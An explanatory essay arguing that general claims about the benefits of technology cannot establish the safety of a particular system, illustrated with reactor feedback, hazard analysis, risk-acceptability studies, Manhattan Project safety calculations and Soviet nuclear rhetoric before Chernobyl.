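# General arguments for technological progress and the safety of particular systems

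## Three separate questions about a technology

A general argument for progress is that people should welcome or trust a technology because technology as a whole has benefited them. The opposite argument is that people should resist a technology because technology in general has gone too far. Advocates and critics have used these arguments about nuclear reactors, airliners, a deep-sea submersible and, most recently, advanced artificial intelligence. To find out whether a particular reactor or aircraft will fail, engineers study its design, construction and operation. Neither general argument contains that information.

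Public debates about a technology tend to run three questions together. The evaluative question is whether a technology, or technology in general, is worth having. The physical safety question is what sequence of events could lead a particular system to cause harm, and how likely that is. The third question is whether to build the system, which depends on its value, its dangers and a judgment about who should bear those dangers. A favorable answer to one question doesn't require a favorable answer to another. For example, a person can think that nuclear power is a great good but one particular plant is dangerous, or that private jets waste fuel but a certain jet is airworthy.

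### The form of the general argument

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, an essay from an American think tank that favours free markets, contains a clear specimen of the case for progress. Its author regrets that Americans have come to fear new technology and a growing economy, when people owe most of their present well-being to the two. As an answer to the evaluative question, that may well be right. The trouble starts when somebody takes the same fact as a reason to trust a particular machine. Written out, the argument then runs:

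1. Technology as a whole has made people's lives much better.
2. This reactor is a technology.
3. Therefore this reactor is safe.

The deduction is invalid because its conclusion can easily be false while its premises are true. The premise about technology as a whole concerns a total, which can be large and positive even when some of the items in it are terrible. Logicians call this mistake the fallacy of division. Changing the conclusion to "this reactor is worth building" does not repair the deduction, for the same reason. Making it valid would require strengthening the opening premise to "every technology is safe", which nobody believes.

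The record of past technologies can still support an argument about probability. Suppose that 95 out of 100 earlier technologies never caused a serious accident. Someone who knew nothing else about the reactor might start from a 5 percent chance that it will cause one. Statisticians call this a prior probability, an estimate made before looking at evidence about the case itself. The 100 earlier technologies are the reference class, the group with which the new case is compared, and the 5 percent is the base rate. How much weight the base rate deserves depends on how closely those technologies resemble the reactor. Calculating it requires a count of accidents. A record of benefits, such as people living longer and better than their great-grandparents, is not enough, because it is compatible with many different accident rates.

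### Two reactors that differ in one feedback

Two hypothetical nuclear reactors have the same output, the same owner and equally good crews. Water cools both, and some of it boils. They differ only in the sign of the void coefficient, the change in reactivity when more of the cooling water turns to steam. Reactivity is how far the chain reaction is from exactly sustaining itself. Power rises when reactivity is positive, falls when it is negative and holds steady when it is zero. Extra steam lowers reactivity in the "minus" reactor and raises it in the "plus" reactor. Either sign is possible because water slows neutrons down, which helps the chain reaction, but also absorbs some of them, which hinders it. The materials and proportions of the core determine which effect is larger.

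Now let the power drift up by 1 percent. More water boils in both reactors. In the minus reactor the extra steam pushes the power back down, and in the plus reactor it pushes the power further up, which boils more water. A very simple model shows how far apart this takes them. Let x be the power as a multiple of its intended level, so that x = 1 is normal running. For small disturbances the power changes at a rate roughly proportional to the reactivity and to the power itself, and in this example the reactivity is proportional to the excess power, x − 1. Together that gives

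dx/dt = r · x · (x − 1)

where r is negative for the minus reactor and positive for the plus reactor. Take 0.1 per second as an invented size for r, and start both at x = 1.01. After thirty seconds the minus reactor is about 0.05 percent above its normal power. The plus reactor is 25 percent above, and the equation has its power heading for infinity at around forty-six seconds.

No real reactor would follow the equation that far, because hot fuel absorbs more neutrons, control rods go in, or the core breaks apart. Good automatic controls might keep the plus reactor steady for years, as flight computers do for some aircraft that no pilot could fly unaided, and the minus reactor could still overheat if it lost its cooling water. The sign of one coefficient is therefore far from a full answer to the physical safety question. But the minus reactor damps this disturbance without help, while the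 plus reactor always depends on something else acting in time.

Every general argument applies equally to the plus reactor and the minus reactor. Electricity has lengthened lives, people once feared railways, and growth pays for hospitals, whichever reactor we consider. Complaints that technology has gone too far also apply equally to both. These arguments therefore cannot prove a conclusion such as "this reactor is stable", because their premises hold for both reactors and the conclusion holds for only one. They cannot make the conclusion more probable either. Suppose an inspector does not know which of the two reactors they are inspecting. Evidence should change the inspector's odds only if it is more probable for one reactor than for the other, and the history of technology is equally probable for both. A measurement of the void coefficient would change the odds. The coefficient was positive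 for the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986.

### Why news of benefits sounds like news of safety

A list of benefits reassures people even though it is no evidence about a feedback. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested one explanation, that people judge both the risk and the benefit of a technology from a single overall feeling about it. Someone who likes nuclear power will then rate it both useful and safe. In reality, risk and benefit tend, if anything, to rise together, because societies seldom tolerate things that are both dangerous and useless.

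In their first experiment, 54 psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated the risk and the benefit of 23 items, from bicycles to chemical plants. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating. If a quick feeling drives both ratings, time pressure should strengthen the correlation between them. Averaged over the items, the correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it.

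The second experiment is closer to the general argument for progress. The researchers had 213 students at the University of Oregon rate nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each one, and rate them again. Each student read only about high benefits, only about low benefits, only about high risks or only about low risks. The high-benefit text on nuclear power described freedom from oil imports and economic growth but did not mention accidents. Average ratings of the attribute that a text left out generally changed too. Students who read that nuclear power was low in risk lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02. Across the twelve combinations of text and technology, the shifts in the two ratings correlated at −0.75. Individual answers were much less consistent. Only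 half of the 657 trials produced the intended change in the rating that the text addressed, and the other rating moved as predicted in just 45 percent of those trials.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about high benefits lowered judged risk by 0.62 points on the ten-point scale, but reading about low benefits did not raise it. Efendic and colleagues also point out that neither experiment showed that feeling links judgments of risk and benefit, since people may simply take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good.

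Whatever the mechanism, these results help explain how an argument that does not mention accidents can make an audience less worried about them. The results are mostly modest shifts in ratings, which do not affect how steam behaves in a reactor core. They also do not prove that the reassured readers were wrong. A reader who began with an exaggerated fear of natural gas would have ended closer to the truth, but only by luck.

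### Benefit, probability and loss

The decision whether to build brings value and danger together, and the simplest way to write it down is as a comparison. Let B be the benefit of building, L the loss if an accident happens, and p the probability of that accident over the same period. Then build if

B > p × L

The word "risk" causes confusion at this point. Hansson (2004) notes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that technical writers use it for an unwanted event, its cause, its probability and its statistical expectation value, which here is p × L.

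Suppose, using invented figures for illustration, that either reactor brings in $100 million a year more than it costs to run (B), and that its worst accident would cost $50 billion (L). The break-even value of p is B divided by L, or 1 in 500 per year. If the minus reactor has an accident probability of 1 in 100,000 per year, its expected loss is $500,000 a year, or 1/200 of the benefit. If the plus reactor, with poor controls, has a probability of 1 in 100 per year, its expected loss is $500 million a year, or five times the benefit.

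Evidence that electricity makes people healthier and richer bears on B, and so does a critic's claim that the power would go to waste. Estimates of how much radioactive material could escape, and how many people live downwind, bear on L. Studies of the machine and its operators bear on both p and L, since different failures release different amounts. The general argument for progress bears almost entirely on B, and can bear on p only through a base rate. If B doubles, the highest p that the comparison allows rises from 1 in 500 to 1 in 250, but the actual p doesn't change. People can easily slip from thinking "this is worth some danger" to thinking "this is not very dangerous", and the Oregon students' ratings suggest that many do.

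The choice is also rarely between one reactor and nothing. When both reactors are on offer, the buyer compares B minus one expected loss with B minus the other, and B cancels out because the electricity is identical. Sven Ove Hansson's *Fallacies of risk* (2004), which lists ten bad arguments common in public debate, calls the corresponding mistake the "sheer size fallacy": people accept X, Y is a smaller risk than X, so they should accept Y. One of its examples is the claim that people must accept a chemical exposure because lightning is more dangerous, although nobody is choosing between the two. A pesticide should be compared with the other pesticides, or the methods without pesticides, that could replace it. Defending the plus reactor on the ground that driving kills more people makes the same mistake when the minus reactor is for sale.

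### What a hazard analysis does

Engineers estimate p with a hazard analysis, a systematic study of how a particular system can fail, what the consequences would be, and what would prevent the failure. For example, a domestic boiler might have a gas burner under a closed tank of water and a thermostat that turns the burner off at 60 °C. If the thermostat fails, a cut-out shuts off the gas at 85 °C. If the cut-out fails too, a relief valve opens before the pressure exceeds what the tank can withstand, and hot water drains through a pipe.

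The analyst first describes the boiler's parts, how people use it, and its operating limits, which are the measurable bounds it must stay within for the analysis to hold. Here the limits are a temperature and a pressure. The analyst then lists the ways the boiler could hurt somebody. The tank could burst, the burner could fill the room with carbon monoxide, gas could leak, or a tap could scald a child.

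Each of these harms needs its own study. For the burst, the analyst works backwards from the event to its causes. The tank bursts only if the pressure exceeds its strength, which requires the burner to keep running and the valve to stay shut. For that to happen, the thermostat must have stuck on, the cut-out must have failed and limescale must have blocked the valve. Engineers draw such chains as a diagram called a fault tree. They also work forwards, asking what happens if each part in turn fails, which reveals lesser problems such as a valve that sticks open and floods the floor.

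The next step is to estimate how likely each fault is, again with invented numbers. The thermostat sticks on once in 100 years of use, the cut-out fails 1 time in 1,000 when needed, and limescale has blocked 1 valve in 100. If the three faults are independent, the frequency of a burst is 1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 10 million per year. This step makes the study a probabilistic risk assessment, a hazard analysis that estimates how often accidents will happen by combining the probabilities of component failures and human errors.

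Suppose the analyst then opens the casing and finds that the thermostat and the cut-out share one temperature probe, and that a faulty probe nearly always causes the thermostat to stick when it does. The cut-out will therefore fail together with the thermostat. The frequency becomes roughly 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000, which is a thousand times higher. More testing of the separate parts would not have revealed this, because the analyst had to look at how they fit together to find it.

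The analyst must also work out the loss. When the tank splits, some of the water that pressure had kept liquid above 100 °C flashes into steam. Steam at ordinary pressure fills about 1,600 times the volume of the water it came from, so a burst can wreck a house. Finally, the analyst looks for changes that would break the chain of events, such as a second probe and a yearly test of the valve, and repeats the calculation. The new figure holds only while the owner keeps up the tests. The analyst can do all this without knowing whether central heating has been good for humanity.

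For a power station the arithmetic is harder to trust, as the physicist Alvin Weinberg explained in *Science and trans-science* (1972). Analysts knew from tests how often transistors and control-rod bearings fail, and they combined such figures into estimates of perhaps one catastrophe in 10 million years of reactor operation. But they had no proof that they had thought of every way a reactor could fail. They also could not check the estimates against experience, because it would take 1,000 reactors running for 10,000 years to see one such accident on average.

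Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that can be stated in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. Experts agree that if every safety rod in a boiling water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, there would be a catastrophe unless further countermeasures came into play. Whether all the rods can ever fail together is a trans-scientific question, and experts with good credentials disagreed about it. Often the experiment needed to answer such a question would be too large. Directly testing whether 150 millirems of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent, at 95 percent confidence, would take about 8 billion mice. A letter to the journal *Minerva*, headed *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never settle with questions that it cannot settle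 yet. The distinction matters for reactors because more operating experience may reveal an unforeseen way of failing.

These reasons to distrust a very small p do not justify falling back on the general argument, because the history of progress does not contain the missing failure either. Engineers can sometimes do better by changing the design. American rules had allowed an average dose of 170 millirems a year to people near a nuclear plant, and scientists fought over whether that was harmful. According to Weinberg, the dispute mattered much less once manufacturers could build reactors that emitted a hundredth of that or less.

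### What an exact probability leaves open

Someone who knew p exactly would still have to ask how much risk is acceptable. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to answer that question from accident statistics. He reasoned that society arrives by trial, error and correction at an acceptable balance between the benefits of technology and the deaths it causes, so past records should reveal what people will accept. He tentatively concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, that the risk of death from disease seems to serve as a yardstick for other risks, and that the acceptable risk rises with roughly the third power of the benefit. By that last estimate, a technology with twice the benefit could carry about eight times the risk.

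The third-power rule did not hold up when Otway and Cohen reanalyzed Starr's data in *Revealed Preferences* (1975). Part of his evidence was that accident rates among miners rose with about the cube of their wages, but most of a miner's wage pays for the work, not the danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for the work, the relationship became nearly linear. Starr's voluntary activities fitted a power of 1.8. After the removal of a point that he had placed arbitrarily on the benefit scale, the three remaining points for involuntary activities fitted a power of about six. At those powers, doubling the benefit would permit about three and a half times the risk for voluntary activities and about sixty-four times for involuntary ones. Otway and Cohen acknowledged that Starr had hedged his findings properly and that later writers had relied on them too heavily.

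People also put up with risks they do not find acceptable. In *How safe is safe enough* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies. The members generally thought that current levels of risk were too high, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that society had already reached the right balance over time. Even a correct version of Starr's rule would only help people judge p once they knew its value.

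His contrast between voluntary and involuntary risks also suggests that people respond to the same p differently depending on whether they chose the exposure, which the product p × L does not take into account. The product also treats one certain death as equal to a 1 in 1,000 chance of a thousand deaths, and many people would not. Hansson (2005) calls this weighting by probability "normatively controversial", meaning that it rests on a moral view that people can reasonably dispute. Hansson's *Seven Myths of Risk* includes among the myths the belief that decisions should weigh total risks against total benefits. A power plant's total benefits can far exceed its total risks even if the electricity goes to a city and the risks fall on one village downwind.

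Being able to measure a risk does not qualify scientists to decide whether anyone should take it. Hansson calls it the "technocratic fallacy" to infer that scientists should decide whether something is acceptable because its degree of danger is a scientific question. Weinberg, who worked in the nuclear industry, came to much the same view. He thought that public argument, despite its exaggerations, had helped make American reactors safer, and he left the decision whether to build a supersonic airliner to politics because it depended on values.

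*Fallacies of risk* (Curry 2013), a climate scientist's commentary on Hansson's catalogue, adds that each fallacy has a converse. The converse of the technocratic fallacy would be to conclude that, since acceptability is a matter of values, voters should also decide how dangerous a technology is. Weinberg did not support that either. He thought the scientific answer to what would happen in a reactor after all its safety rods had failed was indisputable, and experts thought public debate could add only confusion.

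## The Manhattan Project's safety calculations, 1942 to 1954

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, had a strong argument for hurrying. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and physicists who had fled Europe feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. Officials acted on that fear by negotiating with the DuPont company over a $350 million plutonium works before anyone had shown that a reactor would run (US Department of Energy, *The First Reactor*, 1982). By 1954 the feared rival was the Soviet Union, but the argument was still that delay was dangerous because an enemy might get there first.

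Urgency raises the benefit B in the comparison B > p × L, but not the accident probability p. During these years physicists had to work out whether a reactor under a Chicago stadium would run away, whether a bomb would ignite the air, and how powerful a hydrogen bomb would be. They were right about the reactor and the air, but their estimate of the hydrogen bomb's power was off by a factor of three.

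### Delayed neutrons and the 0.65 percent margin

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, each of which may split another nucleus. The multiplication factor, written k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. The rest escape or are absorbed by atoms that do not split. If k is 0.9, a thousand fissions lead to 900, then 810, and the reaction dies out. If k is exactly 1, the reactor is critical and its power holds steady. Above 1, the power grows by the same proportion in every generation of neutrons. When k is close to 1, reactivity is about k − 1.

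The speed of that growth depends on how long a generation lasts. In a graphite reactor, a neutron takes very roughly a thousandth of a second to slow down, diffuse through the graphite and split a nucleus. If every neutron came out at the instant of fission, a reactor with k = 1.0006 would multiply its power by 1.0006 a thousand times a second. Its power would double about every 1.2 seconds, too fast for anyone to control by hand.

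About 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium-235, the isotope that accounts for most of the fission, are delayed. The fragments of split nuclei emit them after about 13 seconds on average. The rest, called prompt neutrons, appear within about a trillionth of a second. Averaged over all the neutrons, a generation therefore lasts about 0.0065 × 13, or 0.085 seconds, and with k = 1.0006 the power doubles roughly every 100 seconds. The reactors of the early 1940s all ran this way, according to *Critical Assemblies* (2021), a history of early nuclear experiments.

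The averaging works only while the reaction needs the delayed neutrons to keep going. Prompt neutrons make up 99.35 percent of the total, so their multiplication factor on their own is 0.9935 × k, which reaches 1 when k is about 1.0065. The reactor is then prompt critical, meaning the reaction can keep going without the delayed neutrons. At k = 1.01 the power doubles every fifth of a second.

A wartime Los Alamos report, *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, describes a prompt chain reaction as explosive, but an overheating graphite reactor would melt or break apart long before it released energy like a bomb. The reaction grows much more slowly in graphite, where a neutron generation lasts a thousandth of a second, compared with about a hundred-millionth of a second in a bomb's metal core.

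### Fermi's pile in Chicago

Enrico Fermi, a physicist who had left Fascist Italy in 1938, built the first reactor in the autumn of 1942. Chicago Pile-1 stood in a squash court under the stands of the University of Chicago's stadium. It contained nearly 400 tons of graphite bricks, with about 46 tons of uranium metal and uranium oxide spaced among them. The graphite slowed the neutrons so that they would split more nuclei, and cadmium strips limited the reaction by absorbing neutrons. The pile had no radiation shielding or cooling, according to the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*.

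Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the project, had wanted the experiment outside the city, but the building for it was late. Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the Chicago laboratory, avoided asking the university's president for permission because the president would have had to refuse. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an essay on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of AI, argues that the pile, which had no inspectors, rulebooks or committees, avoided a meltdown because Fermi understood it.

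That account is mostly fair, but it leaves out some good engineering. Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952) explains that any one of the cadmium strips could alone hold the pile below criticality. Two safety rods were held outside the pile by catches. If the neutron count passed a set limit, the catches released and weights pulled the rods in within about two seconds. Norman Hilberry, one of the physicists, stood by with an axe to cut the rope of an emergency rod, and three men waited on a platform with a cadmium solution to pour over the pile. An automatic rod slammed in during the morning of the test because somebody had set its limit too low, and Fermi then sent everyone to lunch.

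Two seconds is enough time to insert the rods when the power doubles every minute or two. If k had reached 1.01, the power would have grown about a thousandfold in that time. The rods could therefore protect Chicago only if k stayed low, and Fermi kept it low by measuring the pile as it grew.

Every night Fermi's team left a piece of indium foil near the center of the unfinished pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive it had become. This activity grows without limit as k approaches 1, which makes it hard to plot, so Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the activity to get a number that falls to zero at criticality. It was 25 at layer 51 and 9.5 at layer 54. A straight line through those two points reaches zero just before layer 56, where the pile became critical. The builders added one more layer and stopped. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006,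 less than a tenth of the way to prompt criticality.

The measurements mattered because the earlier estimates had erred in the dangerous direction. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account of the project, reports that the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Fermi concluded that his preliminary experiments had put k too low by 0.003 or 0.004, about half the margin between criticality and prompt criticality. The original plan was to build a complete sphere. Neutron leakage falls with the square of the radius, and a rough extension of Fermi's figures on that basis gives the full sphere a k of nearly 1.01 with all the cadmium removed. Following the plan without measurements would therefore not have ensured the crew's safety, although in practice they would probably have noticed the reaction taking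 off while some rods were still in.

On December 2, 1942, Fermi tested his predictions again before relying on them. He had the physicist George Weil draw out the last control rod in steps. After the first step, with k still below 1, the neutron count leveled off at the point Fermi had predicted on the chart. His predictions for the later steps were also correct. These tests would have exposed most serious mistakes in the theory while the pile was still harmless. In midafternoon he told Weil to pull the rod out another foot, and told Compton that this time the trace would keep climbing. It did, and the run ended at a power of about half a watt.

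According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chicago Pile-1* (2016), somebody asked Fermi before the experiment what he would do if anything went wrong, and he replied, "I will walk away – leisurely." A leisurely response was plausible only because delayed neutrons slow the growth of the chain reaction enough for people to control it.

### How far the power rose

The best-known figure for the growth in power during the first run is about 16,000-fold. *If Anyone Builds It* derives this from a doubling every two minutes for 28 minutes, which is 14 doublings (2^14 = 16,384).

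Both inputs are doubtful. The Department of Energy and *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor programs, also give 28 minutes, from 3:25 to 3:53 p.m. But a footnote in *The First Reactor* moves the official start to 3:36, which leaves 17 minutes. The museum says Fermi ordered the shutdown after less than five minutes, and Science Musings' *Chicago, December 1942* gives four and a half. The accounts also disagree on how the run ended. The Department of Energy says Fermi called for the emergency rod, but Fermi wrote that the automatic safety device operated.

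As for the doubling time, Fermi wrote that the intensity doubled about every minute with all the cadmium out. He also gave a "relaxation time" of about two minutes for the same condition. Smyth defined relaxation time as the time needed to double, which may be where the two-minute doubling comes from. Physicists more often mean the time in which something grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. In that sense two minutes corresponds to a doubling every 83 seconds, which fits better with Fermi's other figure and with the estimate of 100 seconds from delayed neutrons. The choice makes an enormous difference to the growth:

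| Length of run | Doubling every 2 minutes | Doubling every 83 seconds | Doubling every minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 minutes | 5-fold | 9-fold | 23-fold |
| 17 minutes | 360-fold | 4,900-fold | 130,000-fold |
| 28 minutes | 16,000-fold | 1.2 million-fold | 270 million-fold |

The largest entries cannot be right. Fermi's formula for converting the foil's activity into power gives about 3 milliwatts at 54 layers, before the pile could sustain a reaction. Reaching half a watt from there takes a factor of less than 200, and the finished pile, just below criticality, should have started at a higher power still. The arithmetic behind the 16,000 is correct, but the power probably did not double without interruption from 3:25 onwards, and the real growth was probably much smaller. The difference hardly matters for safety, because at k = 1.0006 a person has time to react in either case.

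### What a wrong theory could have done

Even a k of 1.0006 would have become dangerous if the pile had been left running unattended. Its power would have risen from half a watt to a megawatt in 21 doublings, which at 100 seconds each is 35 minutes. This estimate ignores any change in k as the pile warmed up, which might have slowed the rise. Without cooling, the uranium could have melted or the graphite could have caught fire.

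If Anyone Builds It considers a worse case, in which some unknown effect of the rising neutron intensity pushed k from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone could pour in the cadmium. It says America would then have a "Chicago Exclusion Zone" today. Fermi's tests below criticality could not have ruled out an effect that appears only at higher power. Steam has an effect of this kind in some later reactors, but the pile contained no water. Fermi reduced the danger by stopping at half a watt. Ten days later he went up to about 200 watts and stopped there to limit the radiation reaching people outside.

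I give less weight to the exclusion zone than to the claim in Science Musings that a runaway reaction would have killed everyone in the room.

A new pile held almost none of the radioactive fission products that build up in a power reactor over months, so it could have contaminated a city only by burning or by running at high power for a long time. Still, the Atomic Energy Commission's official historians, quoted by the Department of Energy, called it a "gamble" to run a possibly catastrophic experiment in such a crowded place. The fear of a German bomb could justify taking that risk without making an accident any less likely.

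### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the energy released might heat the surrounding air until it fused too, and so on around the planet. His colleague Hans Bethe dismissed the idea almost immediately, but the project's leaders wanted a calculation. Teller and Emil Konopinski worked on it during the war. They and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the surviving version in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, as Los Alamos report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*.

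The Manhattan Project's physicists compared the energy hot air gains from fusion with the energy it loses as radiation. If the gain is larger, the air heats itself and the reaction can spread. Otherwise, the air cools and the reaction dies.

When they calculated the energy gained from fusion, they deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that every fusion of two nitrogen nuclei releases 17.7 million electron volts. The reaction releases that much when it produces magnesium and helium, but other outcomes release less. They also assumed that nuclei fuse whenever they touch, though nobody had measured how often they do.

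The air would lose energy mainly through radiation from electrons. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and an electron that swerves past a nucleus gives off radiation called bremsstrahlung. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes. The three physicists found the temperature at which the electrons would radiate energy as fast as the nuclei supplied it, and used that to calculate how much energy the air would lose.

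They called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. It is in the thousands at lower temperatures. It falls as the air gets hotter, and reaches a minimum of about 1.6 at a temperature of just over 10 million electron volts, or more than 100 billion degrees.

The factor of 1.6 is small, but it already includes the exaggerated assumptions, and no bomb could get the air that hot. The helium nuclei from the fusion travel about 57 meters through air before giving up their energy, so a bomb would have to heat a ball of air at least 57 meters in radius. That would take as much energy as the complete fission of more than a thousand tons of bomb material. At most 1 percent of a fission bomb's energy would be available to heat the air, which multiplies the requirement by at least a hundred. The Trinity bomb, which the project tested in New Mexico in July 1945, contained about six kilograms of plutonium.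 In a ball of air larger than the minimum, the escaping light would take more energy from fast electrons on its way out, which would increase the losses.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller argued that the reaction would lose energy faster than it gained it, and that no available bomb could start it. They still had doubts. The reaction might burn in some less simple way that they had not considered, and even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred meters might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. Because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental data, they called further work "highly desirable".

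According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Fermi was joking when he took bets at Trinity on whether the bomb would destroy the world, and physicists knew by then that it was impossible. That may slightly overstate their certainty in July 1945. In October, Teller wrote to Fermi that the first test had carried a greater risk than a hydrogen bomb would, because their conclusions about it had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to draw that contrast. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory removed the doubt in 1979, when they calculated that neither the air nor the sea could sustain a fusion reaction. The oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and igniting them would still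 take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

### Compton's three in a million

LA-602 gives no probability of disaster. The number people usually cite comes from an interview with Arthur Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. By her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, but the calculations put it slightly lower.

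Buck's account is weak evidence, because he was reporting a conversation about events some seventeen years earlier. Compton had told the story himself in a 1956 memoir, where he wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". There he described the condition for going ahead as a firm conclusion that the bomb could not ignite the air or the sea, and he gave no figure. The claim that the answer came out just under the limit also fits badly with LA-602, where the bomb falls short of ignition by a factor of many millions. Some later retellings have turned Compton's limit into an estimate, as though physicists had calculated a three in a million chance of catastrophe and gone ahead.

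If Compton did set such a limit, it was a moral judgment. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three in a million chance of killing all of them equals about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would never be born. Someone could find that tolerable in a war that killed more people than that on an average day, or could refuse to accept any chance of ending humanity for a military purpose. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics who worried in 1946 about an underwater test, thought the case for running "even the slightest risk" of such a catastrophe looked exceedingly weak to an outsider. Measuring nitrogen more accurately would not resolve that disagreement. Germany's surrender two months before Trinity removed the original reason for haste but did not change the safety factor, which was still 1.6.

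### The missing reaction at Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 5 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September.

The fuel was lithium combined with deuterium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the lighter isotope of lithium, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen. The tritium then fuses with the deuterium, releasing a great deal of energy and a fast neutron. More than half of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7, which the designers expected to do nothing useful. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts that the lithium-7 also reacted. A fast enough neutron breaks it into helium, tritium and another neutron, so it added to the bomb's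 tritium.

More careful arithmetic would not have caught the error, because the calculation left out the lithium-7 reaction. Weinberg saw the same kind of omission in reactor studies. The policy behind LA-602 might have helped. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not know how readily nitrogen fuses, so they assumed the worst. If planners had assumed that lithium-7 reacts as readily as lithium-6, they would have prepared for a much larger explosion and cleared a wider area.

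### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to include this kind of mistake in an estimate of risk. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety calculation gives only P(X | A), the chance of disaster given that the argument is sound. People tend to quote that number as though it were P(X), the overall chance of disaster.

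Suppose that physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that their argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is one in a hundred. The sound case contributes 0.999 × 1/1,000,000,000, or just under one in a billion, to the total risk. The flawed case contributes 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. The total is therefore about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Halving the chance of a flaw would roughly halve the total, whereas lowering the calculated risk to one in a trillion would barely change it.

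Under Compton's reported limit of three in a million, the decision would depend on which of these figures he used. A risk of one in a billion is 3,000 times smaller than the limit, while one in 100,000 is more than three times larger.

The two new inputs are hard to estimate. A general record can help with the chance of a flaw, since people can count how often careful calculations of a similar kind have turned out to be wrong. The benefits of technology are not part of that record, and the calculations for the pile, the atmosphere and Bravo are far too few to give a rate. The risk if the argument is flawed is even harder to estimate, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. For example, an algebra mistake by Fermi would not have made the pile explode.

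A second argument helps if it does not depend on the first. Suppose that two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of a flaw and that the flaws are independent. Both arguments are then flawed one time in a million. If the risk of disaster in that case is one in a hundred, its contribution to the total risk drops to one in 100 million. The case against igniting the air had this structure, because even if the energy balance was wrong, the bomb was still far too small to heat enough air. But the same physicists made both calculations using much of the same nuclear data, so a mistake in the data could have weakened both, as with the shared probe in the boiler.

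## The Chernobyl reactor and the Soviet case for nuclear power

In 1974 the physicist Anatoly Aleksandrov reminded the Soviet Academy of Sciences that critics thought nuclear power was dangerous and could pollute the environment with radioactivity. He answered them by asking about nuclear war: "What kind of pollution will there be then?" Aleksandrov directed the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, the scientific supervisor of a new power reactor, the RBMK. The first RBMK had started up near Leningrad in 1973. On April 26, 1986, another exploded at Chernobyl, in Ukraine. The accident killed about thirty workers and firefighters within months and forced more than 100,000 people to leave their homes.

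Grigory Medvedev, a nuclear engineer who had once worked at Chernobyl, set Aleksandrov's reply beside other official assurances in *Chernobyl Notebook* (1989). He quotes Mikhail Styrikovich, a member of the Academy, who wrote in a popular magazine in 1980 that nuclear plants were "perfectly safe". Andronik Petrosyants, chairman of the state committee for atomic energy, argued that years of operation at home and abroad had shown nuclear plants to be completely safe if the staff followed the rules. He also asked whether nuclear or coal-fired plants did more harm to people and the environment.

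Aleksandrov's reply is an extreme case of what Hansson calls the sheer size fallacy, because nobody was choosing between a power station and a nuclear war. Petrosyants had a better argument, since coal was a real alternative and its smoke was a good reason to consider something else. Medvedev objected that Petrosyants had ignored natural gas, which the country had in immense quantities, and had kept quiet about accidents he must have known of. In 1977, for example, half the fuel assemblies in a reactor at the Beloyarsk plant had melted. Even a fair comparison of coal smoke with a reactor's routine emissions would not show how an RBMK behaves when its cooling water boils.

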